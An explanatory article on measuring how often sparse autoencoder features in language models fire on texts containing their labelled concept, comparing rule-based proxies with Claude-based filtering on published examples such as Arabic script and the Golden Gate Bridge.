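# Measuring feature sensitivity by filtering datasets

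## Sensitivity and specificity of a learned feature

Interpretability researchers break a neural network's internal activity into components called features and give each one a description, such as "harmful requests". A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it switches on when a text contains the described concept. Even if every text that switches the feature on is a harmful request, the feature may stay off for most harmful requests. To measure sensitivity, researchers need a set of harmful requests collected without using the feature. One way to get this set is to filter a large dataset for texts that contain the concept. They then count how often the feature switches on in those texts.

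### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. A single number often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one position in the vector) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more things to represent than neurons gives each thing its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in activation space.

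A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of values, one for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, the dot means "multiply pairwise and add up", bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. It adds up the feature directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its feature's value, together with a constant vector c:

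x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

If wᵢ · x is 2.3 on some token and the offset is −0.8, the feature's value is 1.5, and the decoder adds 1.5 times the feature's direction to the reconstruction. If wᵢ · x is only 0.5 on another token, its sum with the offset is −0.3, so ReLU returns zero and the feature contributes nothing. A feature fires when its value is above zero, unless a study sets a higher threshold.

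Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their training procedure minimised the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with every active feature, and λ sets its size. The penalty keeps most features inactive most of the time. The three SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes several SAE designs, including the TopK SAE, which has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest values. A feature in a TopK SAE can therefore be inactive because other features had larger values on the same input.

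Neither term in the formula refers to a concept. A feature can fire on only half of the harmful requests in the training data without increasing the loss if other features can reconstruct the activations on the other half.

Researchers match a feature with a concept after the SAE has learned the feature. They run the model and the SAE over a dataset and collect activating examples, the texts on which the feature fires. An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for anyone to match with concepts by hand. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most common approach is to show the examples to a language model and ask what they have in common. The answer is the feature's explanation. Researchers often check it by asking another model to use it to predict where the feature will fire.

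### The two measures

Turner, Jermyn and Batson, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) about an experiment in which Claude did the filtering, treat a feature as a detector and define two probabilities:

sensitivity = P(fires | concept)

specificity = P(concept | fires)

The vertical bar means "given". Sensitivity is how often the feature fires on texts that contain the concept. Specificity is how often the concept is present in texts on which the feature fires.

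Take an invented feature with the explanation "harmful requests" and an invented dataset of 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Rate along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 450 | 50 | 500 | Specificity: 450/500 = 90% |
| Feature silent | 550 | 98,950 | 99,500 | |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | |
| Rate down the column | Sensitivity: 450/1,000 = 45% | Medical specificity: 98,950/99,000 = 99.95% | | |

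Suppose a company uses this feature as an alarm, since Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature among the uses of a good decomposition. Nine in ten of its alerts are correct, but it misses 550 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a request is safe, because 0.55% of the texts that don't trigger the alarm are harmful, compared with 1% of all texts.

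Misses also limit what researchers can learn about the model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make this point in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* using a feature for harmful requests. If the feature fires on all harmful requests, researchers can study its role in the network to learn how the model processes harmful input in general. When it misses some, they learn mainly how the model handles the ones it fires on.

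### What doctors mean by specificity

The word "specificity" causes confusion, because in medicine it is the probability that a test comes back negative in someone who does not have the disease. For a feature that would be P(silent | no concept), the figure under the "Harmless" column. What Anthropic's researchers call specificity is precision to a statistician and positive predictive value to a doctor. Sensitivity means the same in both fields, and its other name is recall. (Papers that score explanations rather than features can use precision and recall the other way round.)

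Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, describe a blood test for prostate cancer in 2,162 men. The test was positive in 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer and in 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, so its sensitivity was 98%, its medical specificity 16% and its positive predictive value 26%.

When a concept is rare, medical specificity can instead be higher than precision, and by a much wider margin. If the harmful-requests feature fired on 1,000 harmless texts instead of 50, its medical specificity would fall only from 99.95% to 99%, while the share of harmful texts among its activating examples would fall from 90% to 31%. Because medical specificity barely changes with such errors when almost every text lacks the concept, there is good reason to prefer precision here.

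One weakness of precision is that it depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that contain the concept. If the invented feature still fires on 45% of harmful texts and about one harmless text in 2,000, its precision, which Anthropic calls specificity, is 99% in a dataset where 10% of the texts are harmful, but 47% where only 0.1% are. Sensitivity does not depend on the base rate itself, but it does depend on the mix of harmful texts. If most of the harmful requests in a dataset are of the kind the feature catches, the feature will seem more sensitive than it is.

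All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Monaghan and colleagues report that, in the prostate example, lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 raised sensitivity from 98% to 99.6% but cut medical specificity from 16% to 3%. Raising it to 0.15 gave a sensitivity of 72% and a medical specificity of 57%. For a feature, the most lenient threshold is zero, so a text missed because the feature's value is zero is also missed at every higher threshold. Raising the threshold can still improve specificity, since Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations of their features matched the features' explanations less well.

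### Why activating examples cannot show misses

Activating examples all come from the top row of the table, because a text is included only if the feature fires on it. A researcher who reads 20 of them, or all 500, can estimate how many contain the concept, and so the specificity. The 550 misses are in the row below, so the activating examples would look the same if there were 5 misses or 5,000.

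To score the specificity of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the explanation) to 3 (a clear match). They had no equally rigorous and scalable way to score sensitivity, which they attributed to the difficulty of generating unbiased text about a concept.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when only people with a positive test go on to have the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease.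 Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the scan probably missed about 50 cases, not 5. Scaling both groups up to their full size gives a sensitivity of 57%.

Judging a feature by its activating examples alone is even worse, like doing no biopsies on the patients with normal scans. Every feature would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, and there would be no count of misses to scale up.

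Reading a random sample of silent texts as well helps very little when the concept is rare. A sample of 200 silent texts from the table would contain about one harmful request. About a third of such samples would contain none, giving an estimated sensitivity of 100%. The estimate would drop to 47% with one harmful request in the sample and to 31% with two. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity similarly moved from 77% to 87% when the number of observed misses changed from two to one. A reliable estimate requires many texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires on them, and a filter is meant to gather them.

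### How the two measures are related

Sensitivity and specificity share a numerator, the 450 texts in the top left cell. There are two ways to write the probability that a random text falls in that cell:

P(fires and concept) = P(fires | concept) × P(concept)

P(fires and concept) = P(concept | fires) × P(fires)

P(concept) is the base rate. P(fires) is the firing rate, the share of all texts on which the feature fires. Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by the base rate gives

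sensitivity = specificity × firing rate / base rate

For the feature in the table, this is 0.90 × 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.45, as before. The identity is exact as long as every term uses the same dataset, threshold and unit. The unit is easy to get wrong. For example, a feature that fires on one word per paragraph has a much lower firing rate per token than per paragraph.

Since specificity cannot exceed 1, sensitivity cannot exceed the firing rate divided by the base rate. A feature that fires on 0.5% of texts will miss at least half of the occurrences of a concept found in 1% of texts, even if every activating example contains the concept. This is a useful check because the firing rate is easy to obtain by running the model and counting, and the specificity comes from reading activating examples. The base rate is harder to obtain because somebody has to judge texts on which the feature does not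 fire, so the identity does not remove the need for a filter unless the base rate is available from elsewhere.

It also follows that two features can be equally specific and very unequally sensitive. Here are two more invented features, on the same 100,000 requests with the same explanation:

| | Texts on which it fires | Harmful among them | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
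| Feature B | 50 | 45 | 90% | 4.5% |

Twenty activating examples from either feature would contain about 18 harmful requests, so a person or a language model could reasonably label both features "harmful requests". Feature A would be a decent detector of harmful requests, but feature B would miss 955 of them.

### Sensitivity to what?

Feature B might not be a bad feature, though. Suppose the 45 harmful texts it fires on all ask how to make explosives, and the dataset contains 50 such requests. If the researcher changes the explanation to "requests about making explosives", the feature's sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Low sensitivity can therefore mean either that the feature fires on only some examples of its concept or that the explanation is too broad. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many of their features represent something more specific than their visualisations reveal,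 and they expected this problem to get harder as features become more abstract.

For this reason, some researchers define the texts that should trigger a feature without using an explanation. Tian and colleagues define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) defines it by whether a feature still fires when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. The paper treats a feature as a candidate unit of analysis with no guaranteed meaning, and it warns against treating every miss as a fault, because some rare features may encode exact wording or grammar, which a paraphrase changes.

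## Filters written as rules, tested on Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 features

The simplest filter is a rule that a computer can apply to every token in a dataset. Bricken and colleagues wrote rules for four kinds of text: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a code that turns binary data such as images into strings of letters, digits and the signs + and /. They chose these four because a known set of characters defines each one. They call the features for these kinds of text cherry-picked and point out that a rule for text about fantasy games, for example, would be hard to write.

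They trained a transformer (the standard type of language model) with a single layer, then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the activations of 512 neurons in that layer. They call this SAE A/1, so A/1/3450 is its feature number 3,450.

### Scoring a token with a proxy

Each rule, or "computational proxy", gives a string of text s the score

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s | context) is the probability of the string in the given kind of text, and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. A score above zero means the string is more likely in, say, base64 than in the dataset overall, so a cut-off at zero turns the score into a filter.

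To estimate P(s), Bricken and colleagues multiply the frequencies of the string's tokens. For base64, they treat the string as random, with a probability of 1/64 for each of the 64 permitted characters and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other character. For DNA, the letters A, T, C and G each have a probability of 1/4.

Dividing by P(s) matters most for base64, because its 64 characters include every letter of the English alphabet, so a rule that only checked characters would accept most English words. Suppose that "the" makes up 3% of all tokens and "zf" one in a million (both frequencies are invented). The base64 model gives "the" a probability of (1/64)³, or about 0.000004, far below 3%, so its score is −9.0 in natural logarithms. It gives "zf" a probability of (1/64)², or about 0.00024, which is 244 times its frequency in the dataset, so its score is 5.5.

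The two scripts need a different estimate, since Arabic and Hebrew words are not random strings. Bayes' rule gives

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

After division by P(s), only log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ) remains. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic characters in their own blocks. P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character in the string comes from those blocks and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. P(Arabic) is 0.13%, so the score is 6.6 for a purely Arabic string and −16.4 for any other. For tokens that hold only part of a character, the researchers sampled occurrences of the token and used the fraction that came from Arabic text.

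A feature's value on a token can also depend on the text before it, so the proxy scores several stretches of text ending at that token and keeps the highest score. For DNA, each stretch has at least two tokens, because a single token such as "CAT" often has nothing to do with genetics.

### The Arabic feature

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature A/1/3450 fires. The share rises with the feature's value, from 25% where it barely fires to 98% where its value is above 5.

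The 81% is the feature's specificity at a threshold of zero. Getting from there to sensitivity takes the identity from the previous section and a firing rate. If the feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, which is an assumed rate and not a measured one, then

sensitivity = 0.81 × 0.001 / 0.0013 = 0.62

The estimated sensitivity depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. A rate of 0.05% would give a sensitivity of 31%, and 0.16% would give almost 100%.

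### What the correlations measure

Bricken and colleagues measured how well each feature agrees with its proxy by computing the Pearson correlation between them, which for Arabic was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

They describe correlation as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity. The connection is easiest to see if both the feature and the proxy are treated as simply on or off. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) shows that, as the number of correctly rejected cases grows towards infinity, the correlation approaches

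√(sensitivity × specificity)

The approximation is already good for the previous section's invented harmful-requests feature, which has a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives 0.636, and the exact correlation is 0.634.

A single correlation can't show whether sensitivity or specificity is low. A value of 0.74 could come from 74% on both, from perfect specificity with 55% sensitivity, or from the reverse. If a feature fires on 4.5% of harmful requests, and 90% of its activations are on harmful requests, its correlation is 0.20. Swapping the two percentages gives the same correlation.

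The Arabic feature's specificity is available separately, so we can estimate its sensitivity as 0.74² / 0.81 = 0.68. This estimate is rough because Bricken and colleagues used the feature's actual values, not just whether it fired. A feature that fired on every Arabic token with varying strength would still have a correlation below 1, but weak false alarms lower the correlation less than strong ones do.

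The researchers also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, trained a separate SAE on it, and looked in that SAE for the feature that correlated best with each original feature.

| Concept | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with closest feature in second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
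| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

All four features correlate more strongly with their counterparts in another model than with the rule for their own concept. The low correlations with the rules are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise from training. More likely, the features in both models differ from the rule in the same places. Only reading the text in those places can show whether the features or the rules are wrong.

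### Faults of the filter and misses of the feature

Disagreements between a feature and its proxy lower their correlation, which makes the feature look worse even when the proxy is wrong. If the proxy selects a token on which the feature is silent, the feature may have missed an instance of the concept, or the proxy may be too broad. If the feature fires on a token that the proxy rejects, the feature may have fired on something that isn't an instance of the concept, or the proxy may be too narrow.

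**Base64.** Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the low correlation here to a proxy that is too broad. It gives high scores to hexadecimal strings because their characters (0–9 and A–F) are all base64 characters and the strings look very unlike ordinary text. A/1/2357 correctly stays inactive on these strings, which another feature, A/1/3817, predicts. The proxy accepts them because it compares base64 only with text in general. A model of random hexadecimal would give each character a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/64, making an eight-character hexadecimal string 65,536 times more likely than under the base64 model. Requiring a string to be more likely as base64 than as hexadecimal would remove most of these cases.

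The feature also misses some base64 tokens. It tends to skip single digits, where A/1/2364 fires instead. The tokenizer may explain this split. It merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token suggests that the next token won't start with a digit, and A/1/2364 gives digits much less support as the next token. A third feature, A/1/1544, responds to base64 that encodes readable text. In a smaller SAE with 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. Recomputing the correlation without hexadecimal strings would show how much of the shortfall comes from the proxy and how much from the split between features.

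The DNA proxy is too narrow. It rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space, and also rejects sequences with punctuation or missing bases. In a sample of cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was indicating DNA in all but two. It fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where the 5' conventionally marks one end of a DNA strand. To check whether this was a mistake, the researchers set the feature to zero and ran the rest of the model again. This made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so the feature was useful there.

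A proxy that is too narrow makes a feature look less specific than it is. It can also distort the measured sensitivity, because DNA sequences with spaces are left out of the count even when the feature fires on them. The DNA feature does have one real gap, at the start of a sequence. In the sampled case where the proxy fired and the feature didn't, the feature began firing on the next token. No other feature in A/1 is devoted to DNA.

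Most of the misses of the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, are real. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and A/1/3134 fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last token of a split character, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Counting by token therefore records a miss for half of each split character, even though the feature may not have missed any of these characters.

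**Hebrew.** The main Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a similar problem, but the proxy is also flawed. Another feature, A/1/1016, fires on the token that begins most Hebrew characters, which may account for some of A/1/416's misses. A/1/416 also often fires strongly on spaces and punctuation, which the proxy doesn't count as Hebrew because other scripts share them. The feature's score therefore depends on whether a comma in a Hebrew sentence is defined as Hebrew text.

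Features such as A/1/3134 and A/1/3399 complement A/1/3450 by firing on Arabic tokens that it misses. Later researchers use the term absorption for cases like this, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. To test whether the SAE represents Arabic at all, it makes sense to count a token as caught when any of these features fires, but someone who monitors only A/1/3450 will still miss every "al-".

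### Deriving rules from activating examples

Writing a proxy by hand takes some knowledge of the concept, and an SAE has far too many features to do this for each one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, derived rules automatically for features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They wanted to avoid explanations that are too broad. For instance, an earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop", although the feature fired only on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". Checking such an explanation means looking at many other uses of "stop", which takes a lot of compute when a large language model has to predict the feature's value on each token. Matching a pattern of tokens takes much less compute.

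They adapted N2G, a method that *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced for individual neurons. N2G builds patterns called n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Suppose a feature fires on the last word of "we really can't stop". N2G starts with "stop" alone and adds tokens to the left until the feature reaches at least half its original value, which might happen at "can't stop". It then replaces each earlier token in turn with a padding token. If the feature still fires without the "'t", that position becomes a wildcard that any token can fill. Foote and colleagues also had a small language model suggest substitutes for the important tokens and kept the variants that still activated the neuron. The patterns from all the examples together form the rule.

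Gao and colleagues built each rule from up to 16 randomly chosen activations of a feature and tested it on another 16. They score the rule rather than the feature, so their precision and recall are the reverse of a detector's. Their precision is the share of the rule's matches on which the feature fires, which is the feature's sensitivity to the pattern. Their recall is the share of the feature's activations that the rule matches, which is the feature's specificity for the pattern. The rule for one example feature has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the feature almost always fires when the pattern appears, but the pattern accounts for only a little over half of its activations. For another feature the figures are 0.06 and 0.05, so the rule describes almost nothing about it.

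A method can easily score high on one of the two figures but low on the other. Foote and colleagues compared N2G with two crude alternatives on a six-layer model. One predicted that a neuron would fire on any token it had fired on before. The other also required the five preceding tokens to match.

| Rule | First layer: precision | First layer: recall | Last layer: precision | Last layer: recall |
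|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The neurons look highly sensitive under the strictest rule, at 97%, because it describes so little. N2G does better overall, but its figures fall in the last layer, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts and need more context. Even these precision figures may be too high, because the test texts came from the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. This excluded texts where the pattern occurs but the neuron never activates.

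Gao and colleagues used N2G mainly to compare SAEs. With the same number of features and a similar number active per token, TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall and a little over 0.9 times the precision of ordinary ReLU SAEs. They take the higher recall as evidence that TopK features less often fire without a clear reason. The lower precision means that TopK features missed slightly more instances of their own patterns. Competition for the k active places might partly explain this, though the comparison doesn't test that.

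The rules also fitted better in SAEs with more features and fewer of them active at once. The exception was an SAE with 2,048 features, 512 of them active on every token. The rules scored well there because many features fired so often that predicting them was trivial, which is a weakness in the measure. Precision and recall also don't measure how strongly a feature fires, so Gao and colleagues added another test. They replaced the features' real values with those predicted by N2G, rebuilt the activations and measured how well GPT-2 small still predicted text. The rules captured more of the model's behaviour than statistics on pairs of adjacent tokens would.

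The main drawback of N2G for measuring misses is that each of its patterns ends on a token where the feature fired. If A/1/3450 never fired on "al-", an N2G rule for it would contain no pattern ending in "al-", and those misses would not be counted. Bricken and colleagues found the misses on "al-" because they used Unicode to define Arabic. High N2G precision shows that a feature responds consistently to certain token sequences, but not how much of a wider concept those sequences cover.

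Exact sequences also describe many features poorly. Gao and colleagues say that N2G captures only very simple patterns, and they found features in GPT-4 that respond to the same concept in several languages or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. Later work has made the rules more flexible. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses skip-grams, which are pairs of tokens such as "If" and "then" with other text allowed between them. It finds the pairs through the model's weights or gradients and predicts that a feature will fire if any of its pairs appears. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) goes further, with a rule language that has separate elements for exact tokens, forms of a word and categories of meaning, and can restrict a pattern to a particular context. A computer can check exact tokens by comparing characters, but checking whether a word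 belongs to a category of meaning requires a system that understands the word.

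## A language model as the filter, tested on Claude 3 Sonnet features

A rule that compares characters can find Arabic script but can't tell whether a paragraph is about neuroscience. This became a problem for Templeton and colleagues in May 2024, when they moved from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, whose features respond to more abstract concepts. By then, language models could judge fairly accurately how well a text matches an explanation of a feature, so the researchers used one instead. They had it rate only texts on which a feature fires, which tests specificity. Two months later, colleagues at Anthropic had a language model rate ordinary text, which let them also count matching texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

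### Grading a feature's activations

Templeton and colleagues chose four features for close study. The number before the slash is the width of the SAE, in millions of features.

| Feature | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 34M/9493533 | Brain sciences |
| 1M/887839 | Monuments and popular tourist attractions |
| 1M/3 | Transit infrastructure |

They picked these because the explanations are straightforward, and they warn that the four are not representative of the SAEs. The 0-to-3 scale on which Claude 3 Opus graded their activations describes how well the explanation fits the text around the highlighted token, where the feature fired:

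| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The explanation is irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | It relates to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted token |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted token, or relates to the words nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The strongest activations of all four features received high grades, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. For example, some weak activations of the transit feature were on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A feature's value may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. A feature may also fire weakly on related things, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do on other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may also have separated the features badly, or the explanation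 may be slightly wrong.

They did only one basic check of sensitivity, running the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature fired strongly each time and had the highest average activation of any feature. But these sentences are very clear references to the bridge, so the result doesn't show how the feature handles less obvious ones.

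### The objection to naming features after their strongest activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the names of these features. According to the post, the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is on text that Claude 3 Opus graded as irrelevant to the bridge, and the name fits only at very high activations. The post's author estimated by eye, from the published chart, that these make up less than 10% of all activations.

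A commenter replied that each activation should be weighted by its value, since removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. As an invented example, suppose a feature has 90 activations of 0.5 on irrelevant texts and 10 activations of 9 on relevant ones. Only 10% of its activations fit the feature's name, but they make up 90 of the total activation of 135, or 67%. The weighted percentage is more useful for understanding what the feature does in the model, while the unweighted one is more useful to someone who will get an alert every time the feature fires.

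The post's example of the second use is a plan to shut down an AI system if its "code error" feature fires too much. A low threshold would cause too many false alarms, and a higher one would miss some errors. Anthropic's researchers measured sensitivity at a threshold of zero, which overstates the sensitivity of any feature that matches its label only at high values.

As a quick test, the post also proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature fires on it. By the definitions used here, this is a test of sensitivity because it starts from texts that contain the concept, though the post calls it a test of specificity. The phrase search is the filter, and it would miss every reference that doesn't use the bridge's full name.

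### The filtering procedure

Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic had Claude search ordinary text for the four features' concepts. They published the results in July 2024 in a set of short updates, which Anthropic asked readers to treat like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

They chose filtering because Claude then only has to recognise a concept. If Claude wrote the test texts instead, it would have to cover all the ways the concept can come up, in realistic proportions. The dataset already contains this variety, as long as it is representative of how the concept normally appears.

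The prompt contains a text sample and a "potentially fuzzy concept". Claude first writes out its reasoning about how relevant the concept is to the text. It has to consider how often the text mentions or alludes to the concept and how central the concept is to the text's overall meaning. It then rates the relevance from 0 (not relevant at all) to 10 (maximally relevant).

Requiring a text to be relevant to a concept is stricter than requiring it to mention the concept. A paragraph about house prices that mentions a commute over the Golden Gate Bridge should get a low rating because the bridge isn't central to it. A high cut-off therefore selects texts that are about the concept, where one would most expect a feature to fire. The measurement then provides little information about how the feature responds to passing mentions.

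To check the ratings, Turner and colleagues first tried the prompt on snippets where the relevant feature fires. Different versions of Claude ranked the snippets in much the same order, as measured by Spearman correlation. Few of their ratings differed by more than 2 points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing ratings. The researchers also read some snippets themselves and found the ratings reassuring.

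Related models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement in this check is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be. The check also used only snippets on which the feature fires, whereas the filter would mostly read texts on which it doesn't fire.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets for each of the four concepts. Each snippet was 128 tokens long, about a paragraph, so the search covered roughly 20 million tokens. The main analysis kept the snippets rated 9 or 10.

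Claude 3 Sonnet processed each 128-token snippet as part of a 2,048-token text. Tian and colleagues found that many features stop firing on their own activating examples when the text around the activating token is cut short, so if a feature had failed to fire on a snippet alone, missing context could have been the cause.

**Counting.** A feature counted as having detected the concept if it fired on any token in the snippet, however weakly. This is a lenient standard because every snippet gives the feature 128 chances. If a feature fired at random on a share p of all tokens, it would fire somewhere in a snippet with probability

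1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸

A feature that fires on 1% of tokens would fire by chance in 72% of snippets, so it would appear to detect most snippets about any topic. Most features fire much less often. Fewer than 300 of the roughly one million features in the smallest SAE are active on an average token, so the average feature fires on less than 0.03% of tokens and would fire by chance in fewer than 4% of snippets.

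### Too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge

The filter found too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature's sensitivity. This method has the same problem with rare concepts in general, and wider SAEs make it worse because they learn features for rarer concepts.

Templeton and colleagues compared how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in text with whether each SAE had a feature for them. An SAE had about an even chance of having a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The 34M SAE has about 12 million live features, so it can have features for concepts that occur only about once in 12 million tokens. A random sample of 20 million tokens would contain one or two mentions of such a concept.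 To find 100 mentions, Claude would have to rate about 9.4 million snippets, or 1.2 billion tokens.

A phrase search like the one the LessWrong post proposes could reduce the amount of text Claude has to rate, because a computer can first scan billions of tokens for a name. The measured sensitivity would apply only to texts that contain the name.

### Misses on the other three concepts

The brain sciences, transit and tourist attraction features did not fire on most of the snippets about their concepts, even among snippets that both Claude and the researchers considered highly relevant. Each feature had a sensitivity below one half at the most lenient possible threshold, with 128 tokens to fire on.

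One of the snippets that the tourist attraction feature missed reads like narration from a television documentary about Angkor Wat, the temple complex in Cambodia. The speaker goes up into the air to appreciate the whole site, describes the temple as King Suryavarman's tribute to the gods and a declaration of his own divinity, surrounded by moats that stand for mythical oceans, and then turns to the invasion of 1177. Claude gave the snippet a 9, although feature 1M/887839 didn't fire on any token. Claude's explanation was that Angkor Wat is a famous monument and a major attraction, and that tourists often view large sites from the air, though it included the caveat that the text doesn't explicitly discuss tourism.

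The texts that activate this feature most strongly are quite different. The examples Templeton and colleagues show are all about visiting somewhere: one person complains that the blue lagoon is too expensive to bathe in, another remembers seeing the Mona Lisa without a queue, and a third recommends going to the big attractions at least once. If the explanation were "people talking about visiting tourist attractions", it would be correct for the feature not to activate on a history of Angkor Wat.

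The same comparison for the other two features gives a less tidy picture:

| Concept | Strongest activating examples | A snippet the feature missed | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | People recommending books on neuroscience or asking what to study | A technical passage on proteins that may stop axons (nerve fibres) from growing through a scar | 10 |
| Transit infrastructure | Bridges and tunnels, several of them bottlenecks for traffic | A discussion of a ring road and of when to use a boring machine to dig a tunnel | 9 |
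| Tourist attractions | People talking about places to visit | Narration about the history of Angkor Wat | 9 |

The explanation for the brain sciences feature could also be too broad, since its strongest examples are about neuroscience as a subject, while the passage it missed is about the workings of the brain. This is a less plausible reason for the transit feature's miss, because tunnels appear both in its strongest examples and in the snippet it missed.

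A handful of examples can suggest a better explanation but not confirm it. One could test a narrower explanation by putting it into the prompt and filtering the dataset again. If the original explanation was too broad, the measured sensitivity should rise. If it stays low, the feature also misses instances of the narrower concept. Turner and colleagues conclude that the loose concepts in *Scaling Monosemanticity* do not describe these features perfectly, but they don't report a second round of filtering.

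### More sensitive features than the ones with the names

Turner and colleagues then counted how many of the top-rated snippets each feature in the dictionary fired on. The three highlighted features ranked within roughly the top 0.1% to 10%.

So each of them has some connection to its concept, but the ranking is less impressive than it sounds. In an SAE with a million features, the top 0.1% contains about 1,000 features and the top 10% about 100,000. In the 34M SAE, which contains the brain sciences feature, about 65% of features are dead, meaning they never fired in the sample of 10 million tokens. If the ranking includes dead features, almost any feature that fires at all on the selected snippets would rank in the top 35%.

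The features with the most detections were often poor matches for the concept. For brain sciences, the top feature seems to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies with human subjects, whether or not the studies concern the brain. For transit infrastructure, the researchers couldn't work out what the top feature responds to and labelled it "unknown". The lenient counting rule may partly explain this, since a feature that fires on many kinds of text will also fire in many transit snippets. Sensitivity therefore needs to be reported alongside specificity, and Turner and colleagues plotted both.

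Feature 1M/11480, which responds to descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, had the best result. It fired in every snippet rated 9 or more, but missed some when the researchers included snippets with lower ratings. The measured sensitivity of a feature therefore depends on how relevant a text must be to count as an instance, as well as on the feature's own threshold.

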